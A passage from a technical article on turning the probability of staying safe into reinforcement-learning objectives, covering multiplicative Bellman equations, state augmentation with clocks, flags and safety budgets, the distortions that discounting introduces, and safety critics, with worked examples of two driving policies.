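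Todorov considers the most restrictive assumption to be that the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. A motor that pushes a cart along a rail can imitate or cancel random pushes along the rail, but not a gust that tips the cart over sideways. Many of the disturbances that matter for safety are likewise ones that the controls cannot imitate or cancel.

### Control as inference

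Conditioning on survival turns control into a problem of statistical inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) attaches to each step a binary variable that equals 1 with probability exp(r), where r is the reward, and infers which actions are likely given that all these variables are 1. For ordinary rewards the variable is a formal device, but if r = ln s, where s is the probability of surviving the step, it records whether the agent survived.

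Suppose an agent initially gives equal probability to Steady and Gamble. Given survival, the probability that it chose Gamble is 0.68/(0.64 + 0.68) = 0.515. An agent that acts on this posterior distribution therefore chooses Gamble, the safer policy, only slightly more often than Steady. Getting the safest policy requires replacing the average over actions with a maximum, as in the multiplicative Bellman equation.

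When the agent's actions fully determine the next state, Levine's inference is equivalent to maximising the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. This is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. If transitions are random, the inference also conditions them on success, as if the agent had some control over them. Levine objects that the result is optimistic and risk-seeking, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even if likely outcomes are terrible.

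For safety, this objection applies to the distribution Q\* but not to the value ln E[exp(L)]. The value is correct when exp(r) is a real survival probability, because it is then the log of the safety probability. But Q\* is too optimistic as a plan. Under Q\*, the agent reaches the gritted road with probability 0.735. If it could arrange this, it would survive with probability 0.735 + 0.265 · 0.36 = 0.83. The agent can choose Gamble, but it can't choose what the council did with the grit, so its actual safety probability is 0.68.

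Levine's remedy is to freeze the transitions at their true probabilities and let Q differ from P only in the actions. The objective becomes an expected sum of rewards plus entropy, which standard algorithms handle with small changes, and the Bellman equation again contains the ordinary average E[L]. By Jensen's inequality, the new objective is only a lower bound on the log probability of success. For safety problems, this brings back the error of the plain log sum:

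| | Steady | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Value if Q may alter the transitions | −0.446 | −0.386 |
| Resulting action probability | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| Value if the transitions are frozen | −0.446 | −0.511 |
| Resulting action probability | 0.516 | 0.484 |

Freezing the transitions gives an objective that a real agent can act on, at the price of preferring the less safe policy.

The choice of Q can also be read as the move of a second player. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* apply the variational formula inside the Bellman equation and obtain the equation of a dynamic game, in which one player picks the action and the other picks the distribution of the next state. For the safety probability, the second player helps the agent, since both maximise the same quantity. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues, 2022) makes a common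 argument for exponential objectives, recommending them because they protect against errors in the model within a given KL distance. That holds for minimising E[exp(αC)] with α > 0, where the second player raises the cost. The safety probability has a minus sign in the exponent, so a policy that maximises it gets no such protection.

### Learning V and learning ln V

An algorithm that learns from experience usually sees one next state at a time, which is enough for each update of the safety probability V. If the values at the next states are correct, the product s · V(x′), where x′ is the observed next state, averages to exactly the right-hand side of the multiplicative equation. Todorov's "Z-learning" uses this by moving its estimate of z(x) a little towards exp(−q) · z(x′) after each observed transition. With decreasing step sizes, the noise averages out. In a small grid world, Z-learning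 approached the optimal costs faster than standard Q-learning.

The same procedure fails for ln V. The natural target, ln s + ln V(x′), averages to ln s + E[ln V(x′)], which is below the true value by a Jensen gap. At Gamble's first move, the targets for ln V average −0.511, and more data will not move this average to the true value of −0.386. A learner that applies ordinary updates to log survival probabilities therefore maximises the plain log sum, even if its designer started from the exact formula.

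The bias is smaller when an algorithm samples several next states from the same state and averages V over them before taking the logarithm. With two samples, the expected estimate for Gamble is −0.448. With n samples, the bias is roughly −0.11/n. Fei and colleagues' algorithms likewise average the exponentials over all past visits to a state and action before taking the logarithm.

Over very long horizons, even evaluating one fixed policy is difficult. Moharrami and colleagues study Λ, the long-run growth rate per step of ln E[exp(αC)]. If αC is replaced by the sum of ln s, then $e^{\Lambda}$ is the factor by which the survival probability eventually shrinks at each step. An ordinary average cost can be estimated by averaging along one long trajectory, but Λ cannot, because it depends on the logarithm of an expectation.

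Moharrami and colleagues cut the trajectory into loops that start and end in the same state. If Λ is correct, subtracting it from the cost of each step in a loop, adding up the results and taking the exponential gives 1 on average, so each loop shows whether to raise or lower the estimate. This exponential can have infinite variance, even when the estimate is right. Capping it at a fixed number M makes the variance finite but leads to a slightly wrong Λ. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the cap rises at a suitable rate as the step size falls. To improve the policy, they derive a gradient method for a smoothed version of the capped objective. It finds a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

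### How the need for data grows with the horizon

Theorists measure how hard learning is by regret, the total shortfall over K episodes between the best value and the values of the policies the learner used. Their bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave the first regret bounds for exponential objectives with unknown transitions, which contain a factor of $e^{|\beta|T^2}$. Fei and colleagues trace this factor to the logarithmic Bellman equation, because in the older analysis an error can grow by a factor of $e^{|\beta|T}$ at each of the T steps. In the multiplicative equation, an error grows by a factor of only $e^{|\beta| r}$ at a step with reward r, so it grows by at most $e^{|\beta|T}$ in total. With β = 0.1 and T = 10, the two factors are about 22,000 and 2.7. To achieve the better bound, Fei and colleagues also had to make the exploration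 bonus, the extra value that draws the agent to rarely tried actions, shrink towards the end of each episode.

The remaining exponential is unavoidable in the worst case, since the known lower bounds on regret are also exponential in the horizon. Recent work has settled the exponent in related problems where the learner must find a nearly optimal policy. For infinite horizons with a discount factor γ, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), by Mortensen and Talebi, proved a lower bound that grows like $e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$ and an upper bound with twice that exponent. In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues analysed the same algorithm more tightly and reduced the upper bound's exponent to match the lower bound's, leaving only a polynomial gap in 1/(1 − γ). Their objective applies the discount at every level of the recursion, and with γ below 1 it does not equal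 the log of a safety probability.

Essakine and Vernade's result is closer to the safety problem because it concerns a finite horizon without discounting. For small target errors, they prove upper and lower bounds on the number of episodes needed that match up to logarithmic factors and grow like $e^{|\beta| G_{\max}}$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode. They also roughly halve the exponent in the leading term of the regret.

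We can apply this to survival by assuming that every per-step survival probability s is at least f, and shifting and rescaling ln s to lie between 0 and 1. The risk parameter becomes ln(1/f), and the exponential factor can be as large as $f^{-T}$, the inverse of the survival probability of the most dangerous trajectory that the assumptions allow. For f = 0.9 and T = 100, this is about 38,000.

This worst case has little bearing on a system that usually survives. For positive β, the hard examples behind the lower bound are problems in which a rare and very successful trajectory dominates the average, so the learner has to find it first. In Essakine and Vernade's analysis, the leading error term depends on Var(Y)/E[Y]², which equals the χ² divergence, another measure of distance, between the survivors' trajectories and all trajectories. For Gamble it is 0.22. Since Y lies between 0 and 1, this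 quantity is at most (1 − μ)/μ for a policy with safety probability μ, which is about 0.01 when μ = 0.99. However, all these guarantees concern errors in ln V, and at a safety probability of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in ln V is as large as the whole failure probability.

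## Exact conversion by adding memory to the state

The exponential form of the safety probability is exact, but it requires its own Bellman equation. Another approach keeps the ordinary Bellman equation and changes the state. The product of safety indicators is not a sum of rewards because a safe step contributes nothing after an unsafe one, and the current state may not show whether an unsafe step has occurred. If the state includes that information, the safety probability exactly equals the expected sum of ordinary rewards under every policy.

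The state needs only one extra bit and a step counter. The bit records whether the system has been safe at every step so far. One bit is enough because a product of zeros and ones is always 0 or 1. The counter tracks how many steps remain before the horizon.

### One reward, paid at the end

Hoshino and Nakahira prove an exact conversion in Proposition 1 of their paper. They add a clock to the state. Let $H_k$ be the number of steps left, so that $H_0 = T$ and $H_{k+1} = H_k - 1$, and let $S_k = (H_k, X_k)$ be the enlarged state. This state is absorbing if $X_k$ is unsafe or if $H_k$ is negative. Once the system enters an absorbing state it stays there, and the clock stops as well. The reward is

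$$r(S_k) = \mathbf{1}[H_k = 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[S_k \text{ not absorbing}].$$

By the proposition, the undiscounted value function of this process is the safety probability:

$$v(T,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} r(S_k) \,\Big|\, S_0 = (T,x)\right] = P(\text{safe up to } T).$$

The proof works by checking the return of each possible trajectory. Suppose first that every state up to step T is safe. The clock runs down from T to 0 without the system entering an absorbing state, so the reward is 0 at every step before T and 1 at step T. One step later the clock is negative and all further rewards are 0, so the return is 1.

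Now suppose the first violation comes at step k, with k at most T. The system freezes there, and the return is 0. If k is less than T, the clock stops at a positive number, so the agent never receives a reward. If k equals T, the clock stops at 0 and the first indicator is 1 at every later step, but the second indicator is 0 because the state is absorbing.

The return therefore equals the product of the indicators on every single trajectory, and the two expectations must be equal too. Freezing the system changes nothing that matters, since the frozen and the real system move identically up to the first violation and the product is 0 from then on. (Hoshino and Nakahira start from a system in continuous time and observe it at intervals of Δt. They pay the reward when the remaining time lies between 0 and Δt, which happens once.)

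Write j for the number of steps left. For a fixed policy and a safe state x, the Bellman equation is now

$$v(j,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[v(j-1, X') \mid X = x\right], \qquad v(0,x) = 1,$$

where X' is the next state, and v is 0 at every unsafe state. The indicator that stood in front of the recursion of Abate and colleagues has become the rule that an episode ends at a violation with nothing more to earn.

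On the icy roads, this equation gives the correct 0.64 for Steady and 0.68 for Gamble, so an algorithm that maximises expected return now picks the safer policy.

### A cost at the first violation

The second conversion charges for a failure when it happens. Let $c_t$ be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let the safety flag be

$$\xi_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-c_k), \qquad \xi_{-1} = 1.$$

The flag is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. Charge the agent $\xi_{t-1} - \xi_t$ at step t. Because $\xi_t = (1-c_t)\,\xi_{t-1}$, this charge equals $c_t\,\xi_{t-1}$, which is 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at every other step. When the charges are added up, each intermediate flag appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and the last:

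$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-c_k) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\xi_{t-1}-\xi_t\right) \;=\; 1 - \prod_{t=0}^{T}(1-c_t).$$

The right-hand side is 1 on an unsafe trajectory and 0 on a safe one, so its expectation is the failure probability. The expected charge at step t is the probability that the first violation happens at t, which is the hazard at t times the probability of having been safe until then.

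Under Steady, the charges average 0.2 at the first risky step and 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 at the second, for a total of 0.36. Under Gamble, they average 0.2 and 0.8 · 0.15 = 0.12, for a total of 0.32. The policies are equally dangerous at the first step, so Gamble's whole advantage comes from the second.

On every trajectory, this cost and the reward from the first conversion add up to 1, so they rank all policies identically. The learner receives the cost at the moment of failure, but the reward only at the horizon.

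The identity is algebraic, so it also holds when $c_t$ is between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely a step is to be unsafe. But the flag can then take any value between 0 and 1, so the state must store a real number instead of one bit.

### Survival as a discount that depends on the state

A third conversion uses the per-step survival probability s(x), taken here under a fixed policy. An unsafe next state has value 0, so only the cases in which the agent survives contribute to the expected next value:

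$$v(j,x) = s(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[v(j-1,X') \mid X' \text{ safe},\ X = x\right], \qquad v(0,x) = 1.$$

The expectation covers only next states that are safe, so it does not matter how a violation would change the system's later motion.

This is a linear equation for v. An ordinary discounted value function satisfies $v(x) = r(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(X')]$ with a fixed discount factor γ. Here the reward before the horizon is 0, and s(x) replaces γ. The factor is 1 in a riskless state and 0.6 at each step on the forgotten road. Starting from 1 at the horizon and applying the factors again gives 0.64 for Steady and 0.68 for Gamble.

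If the agent can choose its action, s also depends on that action, and the equation takes a maximum over actions. This gives the same multiplicative Bellman equation as exponential costs. It is also an additive equation with zero rewards and a varying discount, so ordinary methods can solve it.

The failure probability f has its own version:

$$f(j,x) = \bigl(1-s(x)\bigr) + s(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[f(j-1,X') \mid X' \text{ safe},\ X = x\right], \qquad f(0,x) = 0.$$

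Each step adds its own risk, multiplied by the probability of having survived the earlier steps. For the forgotten road, this gives f = 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.64, and half of that is Gamble's 0.32. For Steady, it gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) interprets a fixed discount factor γ as describing a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. In the safety problem, the process really does end with probability 1 − s(x), and the discount comes from averaging over that event instead of waiting for it to happen in a sample.

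This conversion is attractive when s is known, for example from the failure rate of a motor, because the learner doesn't have to experience any failures. If s is an estimate, its error compounds with each step. For example, if the true survival probability is 0.999 per step but the estimate is 0.9995, the calculated probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 0.61, when the true probability is 0.37.

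### How much memory, and when to leave it out

A learner could also make the state sufficient by storing everything it has seen so far. Hoshino and Nakahira mention this as one of the usual solutions, but prefer the clock because it adds only one dimension. In the two-room heating problem, the state consists of two temperatures and a mode. By the end of the 60 steps, the full history contains 61 such states, or 183 numbers, while the state with a clock contains four.

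If there are finitely many states, adding a clock multiplies their number by T + 1, and adding a flag doubles it. The clock requires no more values than the backward recursion, which already computes a separate value function for every step. Since v(j, x) is the probability of staying safe for j more steps, a single table also covers every horizon up to T.

Adding the flag often doesn't require doubling the number of states. If the episode ends at the first violation, the flag is 1 in every state where the agent still has to act, so storing it adds no information. Storing it is also unnecessary if a violation leaves a permanent trace in the state, as a wrecked car does. If the episode continues after a recoverable violation, the value function needs the flag, but a policy that aims only at safety can still ignore it, because every action is equally good once the flag is 0.

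This changes when a task cost still matters after a violation. The agent then has no safety left to protect, so the action with the lowest task cost may be one it should have avoided before the violation. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best policies for problems that combine safety with a task cost require the flag.

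The state doesn't need to include the clock if episodes have a natural end. Geibel and Wysotzki test their method on a 6 × 6 grid with dangerous cells along two edges and two goal cells, one of them next to the danger. With probability 0.21, a move goes in one of the three directions the agent did not choose. The risk is the probability of entering a dangerous cell before reaching a goal, with no limit on the number of steps, so the state needs to contain only the current cell. The policy with the lowest risk heads for the goals even though it gets no reward for reaching them, because an agent at a goal can no longer fail. In a task without such an end, removing the clock means measuring the probability that the system stays safe for ever, which Schmid and colleagues point out is zero under mild assumptions.

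Neither device repairs a state that was already incomplete. Geibel and Wysotzki's main application is a tank that feeds a distillation column. The level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps while the inflow varies at random. In one version, the controller observes the time and the level. In another, it must fix its outflows in advance without measuring the level, and the time alone is not a sufficient state. If the outflow has been low for several steps, the tank is probably fuller and more likely to overflow, but this can't be inferred from the time. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore add all past actions to the state, which grows to as many as 15 dimensions. The lowest risk this controller reached was 0.021, by its own estimate. The controller that observed the level reached a safety probability of 1.0 in all ten training runs, measured over 1,000 test runs per policy.

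A state containing only the time and the level was still not quite enough, because inflows at neighbouring steps were strongly correlated and past levels therefore carried information about the next inflow. Adding the two previous levels to the state improved the results at many settings of the trade-off between risk and performance.

### What the learning algorithms compute

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(S, a) for each state and action, and moves it a fraction α of the way towards a target y after each observed step:

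$$Q(S,a) \leftarrow Q(S,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(S,a)\bigr).$$

The conversions differ only in the target. In the table, the final reward is given on the step that reaches the horizon, which avoids adding a dummy step at the end. Q′ denotes the estimates at the next state.

| Outcome of the step | Reward at the end | First-violation cost | Survival as a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with steps left | largest Q′ | smallest Q′ | s times largest Q′ |
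| Safe, at the horizon | 1 | 0 | s |
| Unsafe | 0 | 1 | not needed, as s covers it |

The targets in the first column average to those in the third, because each target is 0 with probability 1 − s and the value of a safe next state with probability s. Hoshino and Nakahira use the first column, without a discount factor, in a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Their physics-informed algorithm keeps this training term and adds others. Geibel and Wysotzki use the second column to learn the risk.

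Undiscounted Q-learning does not always converge. Geibel and Wysotzki cite two sufficient conditions, one of which is that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state with probability 1. The clock guarantees this, since it ends every episode after at most T + 1 steps.

An actor-critic method learns a policy and a value function side by side. Its critic estimates v, here the safety probability of the current policy, and computes the temporal-difference error after each step:

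$$\delta_k = r(S_k) + v(S_{k+1}) - v(S_k),$$

with v = 0 at absorbing states. The critic moves v(S_k) by a fraction of δ, and the actor changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to $\delta_k\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_k|S_k)$, which makes the chosen action more likely if δ is positive. Since v is a probability, δ has a direct meaning: it is the change in the estimated chance of finishing safely. A violation from a state with an estimate of 0.9 gives δ = −0.9. Over a whole trajectory the errors add up to the outcome, 0 or 1, minus the estimate at the start.

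An example agent chooses Steady and Gamble equally often, and its critic has learned the correct values. The value at the start is 0.66. Choosing Steady gives δ = 0.64 − 0.66 = −0.02. Choosing Gamble gives δ = 0.34 if the road is gritted and −0.30 if it is not, which averages +0.02. The actor therefore shifts towards Gamble, though it takes many tries to detect an average of 0.02 when individual errors are around 0.3.

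A basic policy-gradient method does without a critic and waits for the end of the trajectory:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_k|S_k),$$

where G is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for an unsafe one. With the first-violation cost, G − 1 takes the place of G. The average update is the same, because subtracting a constant from the return does not change the expected gradient. This method doesn't even need the flag in the state, only in the bookkeeping, as it uses nothing but the outcome of the whole trajectory.

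If q is the probability of choosing Gamble, the safety probability is 0.64 + 0.04q, and the average update raises q.

### Where the constructions come from

These devices all predate Hoshino and Nakahira's 2024 proposition. In 2001, Geibel had already defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, meaning an undesirable or dangerous state, and his paper with Wysotzki turns this into a value function. Geibel and Wysotzki add an absorbing state to which the agent moves after any terminal state. This move has a cost of 1 if the agent comes from an error state and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and its expectation is the risk. They apply the cost when the agent leaves the error state, not when it enters, so that an agent that starts in an error state correctly has a risk of 1. Setting $\xi_{-1} = 1$ in the formula with the flag has the same effect.

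They used a separate cost because a large penalty in the task reward may keep the agent away from error states but does not measure its probability of entering one. They also found that methods which define risk as variation in the return could not replace this cost. On the tank, they tried an earlier algorithm with adjustable risk sensitivity. At every setting, it chose the ideal outflow at every step, because that policy earns the best possible return with no variation, whether or not the tank overflows.

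Control theorists came to a similar construction from another direction. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the work of Abate and colleagues to reach-avoid problems, in which a system has to reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. Let A be the set of safe states outside the target. The probability of success is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[X_k \text{ in target}] \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathbf{1}[X_i \text{ in } A]\right].$$

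At most one term of this sum can be 1, the term for the first arrival at the target. Hoshino and Nakahira write the objective as a sum of products in their proof, and credit the idea to Summers and Lygeros. The first-violation cost has the same form, with the unsafe set in place of the target.

Staying safe is a reach-avoid problem in which reaching the target counts only at the final time. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) sets it up this way, with the safe set as the target and everything else as the region to avoid. If the state includes a clock that counts the steps left, the target is any safe state with no steps left.

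Freezing the system has also been used in verification, which aims to bound the probabilities for a given system. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) stops the dynamics when the state leaves the safe set or reaches the target. The probability that the original system reached the target safely by step i, which depends on the whole trajectory, then equals the probability that the frozen system is in the target at step i.

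Lesser and Oishi used the binary flag in 2014 as the "safe so far" variable in their additive version. Schmid and colleagues used it in 2023 to solve problems with a joint chance constraint. In these problems, the product of indicators enters the final cost and depends on the whole trajectory, which rules out ordinary dynamic programming. The flag starts at 1 if the initial state is safe and is multiplied by the next indicator at each step, so its final value equals the product.

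Schmid and colleagues describe this as combining the decision process with an automaton, a small machine whose state changes according to what happens on the trajectory. More complicated requirements need a larger automaton. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable with three values to the reach-avoid problem: 1 while the system is safe and has not yet reached the target, 2 once it has reached the target, and 0 if it became unsafe first. The values 0 and 2 are permanent. If there is no unsafe region, 0 never occurs and one bit is enough again.

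### A safety budget instead of a flag

Some safety requirements allow a limited amount of harm. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *SAUTE RL*, start from a budget d for the total safety cost of a trajectory and add the remaining budget z to the state. If $l_t \ge 0$ is the safety cost at step t and $\gamma_l$ its discount factor, then

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

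Dividing the budget by the discount factor expresses it in the units of the next step, so the same update rule applies at every step without tracking time. Safety costs are never negative, so once the budget falls below zero, it stays below zero.

The safety flag is a special case of the remaining budget z. With a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, no discounting and a budget of 0, z is negative exactly when the flag is 0. A budget of 3 would allow three unsafe steps. For general costs, z is a real number, so it adds a continuous dimension to the state.

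Sootla and colleagues traced the idea to control research from 2005. They implemented it as a wrapper around the simulated environment, which let them apply it to several standard learning algorithms without changing them. Because the budget is part of the state, a policy trained with one budget could also work with others.

Unlike in the two exact conversions, the agent here incurs the normal task cost while z is at least 0 and an infinite cost at every step after that. If the best policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1 and has the lowest task cost of all policies that do. But if every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, they all have an infinite expected cost and, as with the logarithm of a safety indicator, the objective cannot be used to rank them.

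In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n, which makes the costs finite but does not turn them into failure probabilities. The agent incurs a cost of n at every step after it exceeds the budget, so early failures add more cost than late ones. For example, ignoring task costs and discounting, if policy A exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes with 90 steps left, and policy B does so in 50% of episodes with 10 steps left, A's expected cost is 9n and B's is 5n. B therefore ranks higher even though it fails five times as often. Adding n only once, when the agent first exceeds the budget, would remove this error.

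*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the budget state and reshaped cost from Sootla and colleagues to language models, steering a model's answers without retraining it. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and a separate cost model scores the harm. In principle, this state already determines the remaining budget because it contains the whole history. Tracking z explicitly means the value function doesn't have to be trained to compute the budget from the text.

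Their system, InferenceGuard, generates several continuations in blocks, keeps the best ones and extends them. If only complete answers can be scored, a small network guides the search by using the model's internal state to predict the final task cost and whether any budget will be left at the end. The second prediction is a value function of the first kind in this section, with an outcome of 1 or 0 that arrives only when the answer is complete. Ji and colleagues train it on answers sampled from the unmodified model, so it estimates the chance that this model would finish within the budget, not the best chance a search could achieve.

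Their theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 under the same condition as before, that the optimal policy has a finite expected cost. On test prompts from a safety benchmark, with a budget of 10, 100% of answers stayed within the budget for Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, and 91.04% did for Alpaca-7B, which was not. These were the highest rates among the methods compared, but about one Alpaca answer in eleven still exceeded the budget. The theorem applies to an exactly optimal policy, whereas the search tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a learned prediction. The search also checks only whether that prediction is below one half. A partial answer with a lower predicted chance gets the full penalty n, while answers at 0.51 and 0.99 are ranked by task cost alone until they are complete.

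## Discounting and infinite horizons

The exact conversions count every reward at full value, however late it comes. Most deep reinforcement learning code instead multiplies a reward k steps away by $\gamma^k$, with a discount factor γ such as 0.99. An engineer who uses an exact safety reward in such code and keeps the default γ is no longer optimising the safety probability. How much harm this does depends on which exact conversion the engineer chose.

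### A late reward and an early cost

The reward for being safe at the horizon always arrives at step T. Its discounted return is therefore $\gamma^T$ on a safe trajectory and 0 on an unsafe one, and its expectation is

$$\gamma^T \cdot P(\text{safe up to } T).$$

The factor $\gamma^T$ is the same for every policy, so it does not change their ranking. Likewise, with $j$ steps left, discounting multiplies the value of every action by the same factor $\gamma^j$, so the best action does not change.

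However, discounting makes the signal much smaller. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.00004. Policies with safety probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 then have starting values of 0.000043 and 0.000022. If a neural network's estimates are off by 0.001, they can't be used to determine which policy is safer.

The first-violation cost arrives when the violation happens, and that differs between trajectories. If τ is the step of the first violation, the expected discounted cost is

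$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau}\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \le T]\right].$$

Discounting penalises late failures less than early ones, which can reverse the ranking of policies. With γ = 0.9, a policy that fails with probability 0.4 at step 10 has an expected penalty of 0.4 · 0.9¹⁰ = 0.14. A policy that fails with probability 0.3 at step 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27, so the first policy ranks higher although it fails more often.

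This problem does not appear in the icy roads example. The discounted sum is 0.2γ + 0.16γ² for Steady and 0.2γ + 0.12γ² for Gamble, so Gamble has the lower sum and is better for every γ > 0. The two differ only in the second step, and discounting can shrink that difference but not reverse it.

To bound the error, write F for the failure probability up to T. On a trajectory that fails, τ lies between 0 and T, so $\gamma^\tau$ lies between $\gamma^T$ and 1. Taking expectations gives $\gamma^T F \le D \le F$, and therefore

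$$0 \le F - D \le (1-\gamma^T)\,F.$$

The table shows $1 - \gamma^T$, the largest share of the failure probability that the discount can hide.

| γ | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the error within 1% at T = 100, γ must be at least $0.99^{1/100}$, or about 0.9999. Each tenfold increase in the horizon T requires another 9 after the decimal point in γ.

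The same inequalities limit how badly the discounted cost can misrank two policies. If policy A's failure probability is less than $\gamma^T$ times policy B's, A always ranks ahead of B. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, a policy can be up to 2.7 times as likely to fail as another and still rank ahead of it. At T = 1,000, the limit is about 23,000 times.

When the state includes a clock, which ends every episode, the easiest repair is to set γ to 1 for the safety reward.

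### The discount as a constant hazard

Geibel and Wysotzki's reading of a discount factor, as a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, gives the discounted cost an exact meaning. Let N be a random stopping time, independent of the system, with $P(N = k) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. The chance that the process has not stopped before step k is $P(N \ge k) = \gamma^k$, so

$$D = P(\tau \le T \text{ and } \tau \le N).$$

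*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves the same identity for a reward that the agent receives when it reaches a target.

The discounted cost is thus the failure probability of a system that is switched off at random, with probability 1 − γ at each step. For γ = 0.99, this happens after 99 steps on average. Violations that would have happened later are not counted, so a system switched off before it fails counts as safe. When the reward comes at the horizon, step T, an agent switched off earlier never collects it and so counts as having failed instead. Being switched off before step T is equally likely under every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

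A random horizon can be a sensible objective if nobody knows how long the system will run. In that case γ should come from the expected service life, but engineers usually choose a value that makes training work.

### Safety critics with a short view

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a "safety critic", a neural network that estimates how likely a policy is to fail after taking action a in state s. Let I(s) be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The critic learns from the equation

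$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This is the first-violation cost with a discount. Srinivasan and colleagues include the discount to limit how far back in time a failure affects the estimates.

The agent first practises where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator or at low speed. It then learns a harder task, using the critic to filter its actions. At each step it samples several actions, discards those with an estimate above a threshold, and picks one of the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

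The filter's threshold was 0.1, and the discount factor was 0.7, or 0.65 in a navigation task. Episodes lasted 30 steps in the navigation task, 100 for a robot hand turning a cube, and 500 for a four-legged robot. With a factor of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value of 0.7⁷ = 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the filter doesn't block it. At six steps the value is 0.12, and the filter does. This is enough warning for an agent that can avoid the failure within six steps, but not for a vehicle that needs ten steps to brake.

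Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if the critic is exact, the filtered policy's discounted failure probability stays below the threshold, but the undiscounted probability can be far higher. For example, a policy that falls with probability 1/21 (about 4.8%) at every step has a discounted failure probability of exactly 0.1 at γ = 0.7, yet its chance of lasting 500 steps is about one in 40 billion.

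The trained agents did far better than this worst case. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, and roughly three times as often without the critic. In the navigation task, where a narrow bridge runs between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 made the agent walk around the pits instead of between them. So the threshold controls how cautious the agent is, even though it isn't the probability of failure in an episode.

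*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of critic to decide when a second policy should take over. A task policy chooses actions for reward until the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold. A recovery policy, trained to keep that estimate low, then steers the agent back to lower risk. Thananjeyan et al. note that if the discount factor is 1 and episodes end at the first violation, the critic's target is the true probability of a future violation.

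They nevertheless use a discount. When they plotted the critic for their navigation tasks, they found that a higher discount factor gave earlier warning near obstacles, but too high a factor made the estimates "bleed" across the whole map until safe and unsafe states looked alike.

Some of this blurring may be correct. Suppose one state has a 0.5 risk of hitting a wall at the next step and another has none, and that both lead, 20 steps later, to a stretch where the policy crashes with probability 0.9. The true failure probabilities, 0.95 and 0.9, are both high because the policy is dangerous from both states, but they don't help in deciding when to hand over control. A discount factor of 0.8 turns them into about 0.41 and 0.01. A critic given the number of steps remaining could estimate the probability of a violation within the next ten steps, which would separate the states just as well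 (0.5 and 0) and make the threshold easy to interpret.

Across six simulated tasks, the ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. A lower discount factor leaves the recovery policy even less time to act.

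### Constraints as terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "Constraints as Terminations"), build safety into the discount itself. Their agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $\delta_t$ is a probability of termination that depends on how badly step t breaks the constraints. The formula resembles the conversion that uses the per-step survival probability as a discount, with 1 − δ in place of s. Here, though, δ is a training signal that the designer chooses, and the simulated robot carries on walking after a "termination". Only the credit for its later rewards shrinks.

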